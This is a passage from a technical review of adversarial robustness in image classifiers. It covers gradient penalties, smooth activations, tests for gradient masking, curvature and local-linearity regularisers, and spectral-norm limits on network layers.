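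Increasing the penalty's weight to 1.4 and reducing the loss's weight to 0.6 raised robust accuracy to 52.48%, but clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points.

A network can also resist gradient-based attacks because its gradients are uninformative, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked for this gradient masking in several ways. Doubling the iterations in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised the success rate by only 0.02 points. The penalised network's accuracy was 63.59% against PGD examples computed on the adversarially trained network, compared with about 54% against those computed with its own gradients. If its gradients were masked, one would expect the transferred examples to be more effective.

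They found a similar gap on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network. The penalised version had a clean accuracy of 77.74% and a robust accuracy of 39.60% at 8/255, compared with 69.81% and 42.05% for the adversarially trained version. This is weaker support than the ImageNet result, because both robust accuracies are far below the average of 53.44% that *VanillaBench* reports for 98 robust CIFAR-10 models. No independent group appears to have repeated the ImageNet experiment, so it is unclear whether that result holds up.

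### Why smooth activations matter

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute their success mainly to the activation function. Swin Transformers use GeLU, which multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than that input. SiLU is similar but uses the logistic function instead of the normal probability. Both are close to ReLU for large inputs, but they curve smoothly near zero, where ReLU has a corner.

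To test this explanation, they took a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, and replaced its ReLUs with GeLUs or SiLUs. This reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they retrained the network for three epochs to recover it, and gave the ReLU version the same extra training. They then trained each version on ImageNet for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or three-step adversarial training. Robust accuracy is again measured under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255.

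| ResNet-50 activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 points under the gradient penalty but by only one point under adversarial training. The penalised ReLU network's clean accuracy was 16.94%, which shows that training had failed and that the penalty had not simply traded accuracy for robustness.

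The proposed reason is that a ReLU's slope is constant on either side of its corner, so the penalty's gradient does not reflect the jump in the penalty that occurs when a weight update switches the ReLU on or off. GeLU's slope changes gradually, so the gradient includes the effect of that change.

Etmann's toy experiment suggested that these jumps cause little trouble, but they seem to cause more in a ResNet-50 trained with a strong penalty. A gradient penalty can still work with ReLUs in some settings. Finlay and Oberman's best penalised ReLU network classified 41% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 8/255. Their finite-difference estimate includes the effect of any ReLUs that switch between the two images it compares. This may have made training more stable, but the ResNet-50 experiment used only double backpropagation, so it didn't test this explanation.

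Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also needed an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients, because the size of the gradient changes drastically at the start of training. For Swin-B, they halved the learning rate of the adversarial training recipe, began the warm-up at 10⁻⁵ and increased the penalty's weight gradually over the first five epochs. With a non-adaptive optimiser or too high a learning rate, performance collapsed even in smooth networks. They suggest this may be another reason earlier attempts with gradient penalties were inconclusive.

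### Why the gap widens at larger budgets

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also ran a 100-step PGD attack on both Swin-B networks at budgets of up to 32/255. Adversarial training's lead grew with the budget but stayed below 10 points.

The penalised and adversarially trained networks are almost equally flat at the clean images, with an average input-gradient ℓ2 norm of 0.31 for both, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training. Along the path from a clean image to its attacked version, however, the penalised network's gradient grows faster, and so does its curvature relative to the gradient. Its loss starts out lower than the adversarially trained network's but ends up higher. One would expect this from a penalty that measures the slope only at the original image.

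The adversarially trained network has large gradients on nearly all the clean images it misclassifies, whereas the penalised network has small gradients on many of those it misclassifies. Flattening the loss around misclassified images can't improve robust accuracy, because they already count as errors, so some of the penalty's effect may be wasted.

Applying the penalty to attacked images instead of clean ones would address the weakness at larger distances, but it added little to adversarial training. One epoch of training with this penalty raised the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 56.12% to 56.49% and lowered its clean accuracy from 77.20% to 76.62%.

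### Shaping the gradient's direction

A robust network's input gradient tends to look like the image, with large values along the edges of objects. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the size of the gradient at each pixel with the strength of the edges there, both on a logarithmic scale, and found a correlation of −0.44 for the ordinary Swin-B and +0.57 for both robust ones.

To test whether this pattern contributes to robustness or is only a by-product, they trained a network to align its gradients with the image's edges. At each step they picked a class at random, favouring those to which the network assigned higher probability, and rewarded similarity in direction between the gradient of that class's logit and a map of the edges. The objective did not limit the gradient's size. The network reached a clean accuracy of 76.80% and a robust accuracy of 35.02% at 4/255, over 60% of the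 robust accuracy achieved by adversarial training.

They take this as significant evidence that image-like gradients directly cause robustness, but two failed variants complicate that conclusion. When they tried to align the gradient of the loss, training didn't converge. When they aligned only the gradient's absolute values, training converged and the gradients followed the edges, but their signs flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel and the network wasn't robust. So following the edges isn't enough for robustness, and some of the successful network's robustness may come from its smoother gradients.

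In *DeepDefense*, Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025) align the gradient with the input, and do the same for the features in later layers. If the gradient is parallel to the input, a perturbation at right angles to the input has no first-order effect on the loss. But an attacker can choose other directions, and alignment does not limit the gradient's length.

Lin and colleagues report an advantage of up to 15.2 points over adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under one of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. However, they attacked only the images that all the compared networks had classified correctly, so their figures aren't comparable with ordinary robust accuracies. The alignment also fell from about 0.94 on training images to about 0.5 on test images. These results are weak evidence that the method can compete with good adversarial training.

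### Cheaper competitors

The penalty takes less time than multi-step adversarial training but more than single-step adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count two passes through the network per batch for ordinary training, five for the penalty and eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps. By the same count, single-step training with FGSM takes four.

FGSM training can suddenly fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the single-step attack but loses its robustness to stronger ones. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained Swin-B this way, its accuracy after 57 epochs was 52% under FGSM and 9.78% under 100-step PGD. Training with the gradient penalty showed no such collapse over 100 epochs.

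Newer single-step methods are more stable. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 0% robust accuracy for plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, but 42.43% for a variant that changes the norm used to compute the attack. The gradient penalty's 39.60% is close to this, but the FGSM variant used a larger network, so these figures don't show which method is better.

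Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, avoid input derivatives. For a given input, they rewrite each ReLU layer's effect as removing one direction from the layer's values. They then trace these directions back through the weights. This gives at most one input direction per ReLU layer, and the network is likely to be sensitive along these directions. Training penalises the network's response along them, using only extra forward passes.

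To check that these are the directions that matter, Johnson and Rim removed them from adversarial perturbations. The attack's success rate fell from 28.01% to 9.20%, whereas removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 25.42%. An epoch of their training takes as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. Their training method matches three-step adversarial training for ℓ2 perturbations of up to 2% of the image's length, and 40-step training up to 1.2%, but falls behind at larger budgets. Johnson and Rim tested only on MNIST and do not claim that the results extend to higher-resolution images.

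### The current standing of adversarial training

Johnson and Rim still describe adversarial training as the standard for measuring new defences, and the best published results support this. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, three points above the previous record. They trained networks with SiLU activations on 300 million synthetic images, using ten PGD steps per batch and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

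Others have since passed that figure by small margins. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% for an adversarially trained vision transformer, with a clean accuracy of 95.76%. *MeanSparse* (2024) introduced a post-training step that removes small deviations of a network's internal features from their average. A network with this step was the most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* in July 2026, at 75.28%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' model first, probably because it used an older version of the leaderboard.

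*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ranks a Swin-L, the large version of the Swin Transformer, first on ImageNet. The gradient penalty's 51.58% came from the smaller Swin-B. The adversarially trained Swin-B was a fair comparison, but it was not the most robust ImageNet network even at the time. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured 59.56% for a public, adversarially trained Swin-L, so the penalised network was about eight points behind the best results of 2024. Training a Swin-L with the penalty might have closed some of that gap, but they did not do so.

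Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how robust adversarial training could make a network. They trained convolutional networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted a formula that predicts the loss from network size, dataset size and image quality. The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available.

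The estimate extrapolates from their largest training run by a factor of almost a billion, so the exact number is not very reliable. It also assumes that the kind of network and the training method stay the same, and Bartoldson and colleagues expect better architectures and algorithms to help. The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues is a modest example of such an improvement, though it needed 10,000 epochs of training.

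Human accuracy on attacked images may not be much above 90%. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the AutoAttack images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that about 10% of all the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels. In one case, people no longer agreed that the picture showed a horse. Ross and Doshi-Velez had already found, using images of digits, that some successful attacks on fairly robust networks change what the image shows. The standard measure of robust accuracy still counts these cases as the network's errors.

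## When a small gradient does not mean a robust prediction

A prediction can be fragile despite a small input gradient for two reasons. The network may be so confident that its loss is almost flat even though the decision boundary is close. Or the loss may be flat at the image but become steep within the perturbation budget. Both can also cause gradient-based attacks to miss adversarial examples, so a fragile network may look robust in tests.

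### Saturation

The two-input classifier with weights (3, 4) illustrates the first failure. Multiplying its weights and constant by ten cuts the norm of its loss gradient from 1.345 to 0.0023 but leaves the boundary 0.2 from the input. A linear estimate of that distance, based on the loss and its gradient, rises from 0.28 to 305.

When the correct class already has a probability of 0.99995, small changes in the score barely affect the loss. This is called saturation. For a linear classifier that labels every training image correctly, scaling up the weights eventually drives both the loss and the gradient penalty towards zero without moving the decision boundary.

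Saturation alone doesn't stop FGSM or ℓ∞ PGD, because they use only the signs of the gradient, and the scaled classifier's tiny gradient has the same direction as before. These attacks fail when the computer rounds the gradient to zero. If the multiplier were 200, the gradient norm would be about 10⁻⁸⁴. The smallest positive number in single precision is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the attack would have no signs to use. Lower precision rounds even larger gradients to zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, train their networks in half precision but always attack them in single precision, because half precision can overstate robustness.

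Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every component of its gradient was zero, and PGD on the cross-entropy loss was ineffective. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which cannot change any prediction, was enough to make the attack work much better. The network kept 79.67% accuracy against AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack but only 40.22% against the full set of four. (Atzmon and colleagues had not been misled, as they reported 43.17%.)

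AutoAttack's second loss avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. It divides the gap between the correct logit and the best competing one by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits.

### Defensive distillation and obfuscated gradients

Defensive distillation trains one network to reproduce another's output probabilities. It relies on the softmax temperature, which divides the logits before they are converted to probabilities. Finlay and Oberman explain why neither raising nor lowering the temperature can provide robustness.

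A high temperature reduces the slope but also pushes the probabilities towards equality. At a temperature of 10, the small classifier's gradient norm falls from 1.345 to 0.238, but the rise in loss needed to reach the boundary also falls, from 0.380 to 0.049. The tenfold scaling above is the same as a temperature of 0.1, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 instead. As the temperature approaches zero, the loss becomes flat at most images, but the probabilities jump at the boundary and their Lipschitz constant grows without limit.

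Many other defences have relied on gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the design of the defence makes masking unavoidable. They describe three types:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because of a non-differentiable operation or numerical error.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run, because the defence randomises the network or its input.
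- Exploding or vanishing gradients come from very deep computations, such as feeding a network's output back into it many times.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences presented at ICLR 2018 as robust, without proof, to attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, and four of the seven had 0% accuracy under attack when used without adversarial training. For shattered gradients, the attack ran the defence as normal in the forward pass but replaced the operation causing the problem with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. For stochastic gradients, it averaged the gradient over the randomness.

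A gradient penalty doesn't obfuscate gradients in this sense, because the trained network is deterministic and has ordinary derivatives. Any masking would have to develop during training. But several of the failed defences also aimed for small gradients, and Finlay and Oberman acknowledge that researchers had become sceptical of the approach.

### When the slope changes within the budget

The second failure doesn't require an overconfident network. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, analyse it by approximating the loss near an image with a quadratic. Suppose the loss must rise by c before the prediction changes. If G is the ℓ2 norm of the input gradient and ν is the largest curvature in any direction, the smallest adversarial perturbation has a length of at least

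(G/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/G²) − 1)

With c = 1 and G = 1, an attacker has to move a distance of 1 if the loss is linear. With a curvature of 10, the distance may be only 0.36. Removing the gradient entirely would increase it to just 0.45, because the curvature alone raises the loss by 1 over that distance. A penalty that flattens the loss at the image without reducing the curvature may therefore improve robustness very little.

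The formula gives the exact distance in the worst case, when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature, and real networks are typically fairly close to this case. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the two directions on CIFAR-10 and found an average of 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning. Two random directions would give about 0.02.

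### Finlay and Oberman's bound

Finlay and Oberman combine the slope and its possible change into a condition for robustness. Let M be the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class, and let G now be the dual norm of the gradient of this difference. Let ω(ε) be the most that the negative of this difference can exceed its straight-line estimate, over all inputs and all perturbations of size up to ε. No perturbation of size ε can change the prediction if

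M > εG + ω(ε)

A network therefore satisfies the condition when the gap M is large and both the gradient G and the first-order error ω(ε) are small. A small G is not enough by itself. A high softmax temperature reduces G but also reduces M. Saturation gives a large M and a tiny G, but ω(ε) is large because the probabilities change abruptly from one extreme to the other near the boundary.

On CIFAR-10, Finlay and Oberman estimated ω at 1.80 for an undefended network and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. M can't be more than 1, so no image meets the condition. With their stronger ℓ2 penalty, the estimate fell to 0.02, the same as for a network adversarially trained at 8/255. The penalised network's average gradient norm was 0.35, so an image with an average gradient would need a gap of only about 0.2. This supports their view that estimating the gradient by finite differences also reduces the first-order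 error.

The condition would prove robustness if ω were known, but nobody can search every input of a large network for the worst error. Finlay and Oberman instead record the largest errors in batches of sampled images and perturbations, fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima, and use a value far out in its tail as their estimate. The true maximum may be higher, and their results suggest that it often is. They derived six upper limits below 100% on the error of CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ attack, and real attacks exceeded three of them. In the worst of these three cases, the estimated limit was 19.40% and attacks produced an error of 24.92%.

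### Penalising curvature

Adversarial training makes the loss much closer to linear in the input, so a single attack step lowers accuracy almost as much as 20 steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples and attacking it with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Before fine-tuning, the network had 38.0% accuracy under single-step FGSM but 0.2% under 20-step PGD. Afterwards, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

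To find out whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, they penalised curvature directly. Their method, CURE, adds the following term to the loss, multiplied by a weight:

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖₂²

The penalty measures how much the gradient changes over a short step of length h along z, the vector of gradient signs scaled to unit length. Penalising curvature in every direction would need a backward pass for each, so CURE uses only z, along which curvature tends to be high. In a ReLU network, the logits have zero curvature except where a ReLU switches, and a finite step can cross those points.

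Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give h as 1.5, with pixel values from 0 to 255. On that scale, an h of 1.5 spread over 3,072 values would change each one by less than 0.03 of a grey level. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would change each by about 7/255, close to the attack budget of 8/255, so they probably used the 0 to 1 scale.

Fine-tuning an ordinary wide residual network with CURE for 20 epochs gave 83.1% clean accuracy and 41.4% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for adversarial training. A smaller network fine-tuned the same way reached 36.3% robust accuracy, compared with 43.7%. Low curvature therefore seems to account for much, but not all, of the robustness from adversarial training. CURE's penalty takes two backward passes, while a strong training attack takes about ten.

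*Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) penalises the largest curvature in any direction. It reports better robustness than an input-gradient penalty, but only in preliminary tests on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images.

### Penalising departures from a straight line

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, target the first-order error itself. For each training image, they define γ as the largest difference, in either direction, between the loss and its straight-line estimate anywhere within the budget. Unlike Finlay and Oberman's ω, it concerns a single image, so a short PGD search can estimate it during training. Their local linearity regularisation (LLR) minimises

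L(x) + λγ + μ|δ · g|

where δ is the perturbation that the search found, g is the input gradient, and λ and μ are weights. The last term is the size of the change in loss that the gradient predicts for δ.

This measure also detects saturation. For the small classifier and an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, which reaches past the boundary, γ is 0.26. Scaling the weights and constant by ten raises γ to 5.0, even though the gradient norm falls by a factor of almost 600. With a budget of 0.1, which doesn't reach the boundary, γ is small for both versions.

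Qin and colleagues also prove that, for cross-entropy, a small γ limits the change in loss that the gradient predicts, if the network gives the correct class a reasonable probability and a quadratic approximation of the loss is accurate. Penalising γ alone should therefore be enough. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a two-step search and μ = 0, and reached a robust accuracy of 44.50% at 8/255. Adversarial training with two PGD steps gave 0% and left γ at around 10, whereas adversarial training with four or more steps reduced γ to around 0.1.

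The 0% result makes short training attacks look worse than they are. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 48.43% from two-step adversarial training at the same budget, on a smaller network. They think the learning-rate schedule and the attack's optimiser explain the difference.

With both terms, LLR did better than adversarial training in Qin and colleagues' main comparisons:

- On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, LLR had a robust accuracy of 52.81% under their strongest attack, compared with 49.79% for adversarial training. Switching to that attack from a weaker one had cost LLR about two points and adversarial training more than five.
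- On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR had 47.0%, compared with 39.7%. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware.
- On ImageNet at 16/255, LLR had no advantage. Both methods had a robust accuracy of about 6%, and LLR's clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

The ImageNet figures come from 1,000 images and leave out the strongest attack, which would have taken days to run. The CIFAR-10 result is better supported. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.84%, and of the 49 deterministic models Croce and Hein tested, this was the only one whose accuracy was not lower than originally reported. Qin and colleagues used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, in all these networks. Smooth activations also made a large difference in networks trained with plain gradient penalties.

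### Keeping the gradient's direction steady

Catastrophic overfitting is an extreme case of a slope that changes within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked it during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. The gradient at the image had become almost useless for predicting the loss nearby, so the training attack no longer found harmful perturbations.

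The same thing happened in a one-layer network with four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, so even small random changes to the image switched many ReLUs on. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus this cosine to FGSM training. They compared it with two other penalties added to FGSM training. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, averaged over five runs.

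| Training method | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM alone | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM + squared ℓ2 gradient penalty | 46.69% | 13.64% |
| FGSM + CURE | 47.25% | 25.38% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At 8/255, all three penalties prevented the collapse. At 16/255, the gradient penalty became unreliable, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points between runs, while the two methods that limit changes in the gradient remained stable. Andriushchenko and Flammarion say GradAlign does better because it depends only on the gradient's direction, so shrinking the gradient alone does not lower the penalty.

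GradAlign ignores the gradient's size, so it cannot detect saturation. A linear classifier has perfect alignment however large its weights are. For this, GradAlign depends on the accompanying FGSM training, which measures the loss at the perturbed image. GradAlign also makes training about three times slower than FGSM alone, because it needs double backpropagation. On ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255 it brought no benefit, since FGSM training didn't collapse without it.

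Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that a sufficiently large learning rate steers ordinary training towards networks whose loss curves less with the input. This adds almost no computation, whereas an explicit curvature penalty made training about four times slower. However, they measured whether attacks could change attribution maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a prediction, so their results do not establish whether the predictions themselves become more robust.

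### Tests for gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is masking its gradients:

- Single-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Attacks that don't use the network's gradients succeed more often than attacks that do.
- Some images survive an attack with an unlimited budget.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
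- A larger budget doesn't increase the attack's success rate.

The tests with large budgets work because the highest possible accuracy under attack is known in advance. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other, and accuracy should be zero. If the measured accuracy is above these limits, the attack has failed.

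Croce and Hein's results can be used to compare gradient-based and gradient-free attacks directly. Their table includes the network of Atzmon and colleagues and one by Chan and colleagues (2020), who trained the input gradients to resemble natural images. The budget is 8/255, or a nearly identical 0.031 for Atzmon and colleagues.

| CIFAR-10 network | Cross-entropy attack | Square Attack (gradient-free) | All of AutoAttack |
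|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| CURE, wide network | 41.72% | 47.69% | 38.50% |
| LLR | 55.70% | 60.01% | 52.84% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Chan and colleagues | 2.06% | 71.43% | 0.26% |

Gradient-based attacks should be stronger than gradient-free ones because they use more information. They are stronger against networks trained with adversarial training, CURE or LLR. But against the saturated network of Atzmon and colleagues, the gradient-free attack did far more damage than the gradient-based cross-entropy attack, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

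This comparison gives no sign of masking in Chan and colleagues' network, because an attack using the network's gradients reduced accuracy to almost zero, where the original paper had reported 15.5%. But the same result shows that the network isn't robust. A gradient-free attack can expose a defence that hides its gradients, but withstanding one is weak evidence of robustness.

The five signs are not conclusive even as a test for masking. Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs may not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises the later habit of treating them as a sufficient test. The paper studies defences that inject random noise, but the same reasoning applies to gradient penalties.

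Studies of gradient penalties vary in how thoroughly they checked for masking. Ross and Doshi-Velez used single-step tests, which could not rule it out, although direct attacks did more damage than transferred ones, which is some evidence against it. Finlay and Oberman ran PGD and three other attacks that are effective against masked gradients. PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, but one of the other three found a closer one for a significant portion, so PGD alone would have overstated the robustness. Their networks' error also rose steeply with the perturbation budget, as it should when gradients are not masked.

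When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues increased PGD from 20 to 100 steps against CURE, accuracy fell only from 41.4% to 41.1%. Accuracy under a gradient-free attack was 44.5%. AutoAttack later lowered CURE's accuracy to 38.50%, 2.9 points below the 41.4% originally reported, compared with a drop of 3.0 points for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran AutoAttack on GradAlign themselves and measured 44.54% accuracy at 8/255, about three points below their PGD result. CURE and GradAlign therefore seem to provide real robustness, though somewhat less than was measured with PGD.

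Among networks trained with plain gradient penalties, the ImageNet network in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* has the strongest evidence against gradient masking, since it withstood AutoAttack, extra attack iterations and transferred examples. Finlay and Oberman's networks predate AutoAttack, and Croce and Hein did not include them in their evaluation, so the evidence for their robustness comes from the original four attacks.

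## Computing and limiting the spectral norm of each layer

Gradient and curvature penalties act only at and near the training images. A limit on the weights applies to every input, and Szegedy and colleagues suggested one in the paper that introduced adversarial examples. They calculated the maximum factor by which each layer of AlexNet could stretch a change in its input. These maximums ranged from 2.75 for the first convolutional layer to 11 for the fifth, and multiplying all eight gives a bound of about 793,000 for the whole network. They stressed that a large bound doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, but a small enough one rules them out, so they proposed penalising each layer's bound during training.

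### How the layers' norms combine

In a plain ReLU network with weight matrices W₁ to W_L, the Lipschitz constant Lip(f) is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms:

Lip(f) ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ × ‖W₂‖₂ × … × ‖W_L‖₂

The layers' biases don't affect the bound, because they cancel when one output is subtracted from another. ReLUs don't raise it either, because they never move two numbers further apart. The bound is exact only if each layer's output lies along the direction that the next layer stretches most.

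Szegedy and colleagues also assumed that max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each window, cannot increase distances. This is true if the windows don't overlap. In AlexNet they do, so a single value can be the largest in up to four windows. If it is the largest in all four, a small change to it appears in four outputs, which doubles the length of the change.

Smooth activation functions can be slightly steeper than ReLU. Luo and colleagues give Lipschitz constants of about 1.13 for GELU and 1.1 for SiLU, which they call Swish. Ten GELU layers therefore raise the product bound by a factor of about 3.4, unless the network divides each GELU's output by 1.13.

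The product rule also holds in other norms if each layer is measured in the same norm. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, point out that a matrix's maximum stretch in ℓ∞ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, and in ℓ1 the largest in any column. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), these are 9 and 7. Both take only a few additions, but the spectral norm takes more computation.

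### Power iteration

A full singular value decomposition gives the spectral norm, but repeating it for every layer at every training step would be very slow. Power iteration finds only the largest singular value. It starts with any vector v of length 1 and repeats three steps:

1. Multiply v by W. The length of the result is the current estimate of the spectral norm.
2. Multiply the result by Wᵀ, the transpose of W.
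3. Rescale the new vector to length 1 and use it as the next v.

Starting from (1, 0), the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) gives:

| Round | v | Wv | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 4) | 5 |
| 2 | (0.781, 0.625) | (2.343, 6.247) | 6.672 |
| 3 | (0.716, 0.698) | (2.147, 6.355) | 6.7077 |

The true spectral norm is √45, or 6.7082, and the matrix stretches the vector (0.707, 0.707) most. The matrix's other singular value is √5, or 2.236. Each round multiplies the component of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, here 45 and 5, so the first component grows ninefold relative to the second. When the two largest singular values are closer together, v converges more slowly.

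The estimates approach the true value from below because W can't stretch any vector of length 1 by more than its spectral norm. Dividing W by an estimate that hasn't converged therefore leaves its norm slightly above 1. The excess hardly matters for training, but it can invalidate a robustness certificate.

### Spectral normalisation

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) developed spectral normalisation for image generation, not for defence against attacks, in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*. A generative adversarial network trains a generator to produce images and a discriminator to distinguish them from real ones. If the discriminator separates the two perfectly, its output can become flat around the generated images, and the generator then has no gradient to learn from. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by limiting the discriminator's Lipschitz constant.

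Their method stores one vector u for each layer and does the following at each training step:

1. Run one round of power iteration, starting from the stored u. This gives new vectors u and v and an estimate σ = uᵀWv.
2. Divide the weights by the estimate to get W̄ = W/σ.
3. Run the network with W̄, and use the gradient of the loss to update the original W.

One round is enough because a training step changes the weights only slightly, so the stored vector is already close to the right direction. In a test with seven convolutional layers, the norms mostly stayed within 0.05 of the target of 1. Two of the larger layers were off by more than 0.1 early in training but later settled near 1.

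The update must take into account that σ also depends on W. If A is the gradient of the loss with respect to W̄, the gradient with respect to W is

(A − λu₁v₁ᵀ)/σ

where u₁ and v₁ are the singular vectors for the largest singular value, and λ is the sum of the products of matching entries of A and W̄. The second term removes any part of the gradient that would only rescale W, since rescaling W leaves W̄ unchanged. If making the layer's outputs larger would lower the loss, this term pushes the largest singular value down. Miyato and colleagues describe it as an adaptive penalty that stops the layer from becoming too sensitive in one direction.

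"Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks" also compares its method with a gradient penalty on the discriminator. The penalty acts only at points between real and generated images, and these points move as the generator improves. Spectral normalisation doesn't depend on the images, and it takes less computation because it needs no extra pass through the network.

### Penalising the norm or projecting the weights

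A year earlier, Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, had added a penalty to the loss instead:

L(x) + (λ/2)(‖W₁‖₂² + ‖W₂‖₂² + … + ‖W_L‖₂²)

The gradient of half the squared spectral norm of each layer is σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, where σ₁ is the largest singular value and u₁ and v₁ are the corresponding singular vectors. One round of power iteration per training step estimates all three. The penalty therefore shrinks only the direction that the layer stretches most. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every direction, which Yoshida and Miyato worried would discard useful information about the input.

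They aimed to improve accuracy on new images. With training batches of 4,096 images, the penalty gave the best accuracy in all four comparisons, including 88.5% on CIFAR-10 against 86.3% for weight decay. With batches of 64, weight decay was slightly better in two of the four.

A penalty doesn't fix the norm at a particular value, because the result depends on how much large weights reduce the rest of the loss. Gouk and colleagues also object that the penalty adds the layers' norms, whereas the Lipschitz bound multiplies them. In a plain ReLU network, this difference matters less than it seems, because doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves the output unchanged if the biases are adjusted to match. For a given product, the penalty is smallest when all the norms are equal, and that smallest value rises with the product, so reducing the penalty still tends to reduce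 the product.

Gouk and colleagues set a hard limit c on each layer's norm. After each ordinary training update, they replace W with cW/‖W‖₂ in any layer whose norm is above c and leave the other layers alone. Spectral normalisation also scales up layers whose norm is below the target. The methods differ in their gradients too, because Gouk and colleagues divide after the update, so the gradient doesn't pass through the division.

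Scaling down the whole matrix also shrinks singular values that were already within the limit. Clipping reduces only those above it. The table shows how each method changes the singular values of the example matrix.

| Method | Largest singular value | Other singular value |
|---|---|---|
| Original matrix | 6.708 | 2.236 |
| Weight decay, one step of 10% | 6.037 | 2.012 |
| Spectral norm penalty, one step of 10% | 6.037 | 2.236 |
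| Spectral normalisation to 1 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Rescaling to a limit of 5 | 5 | 1.667 |
| Clipping at 5 | 5 | 2.236 |

Orthogonal layers go further and set every singular value to 1, so that no direction shrinks at all.

### Why convolutions are harder

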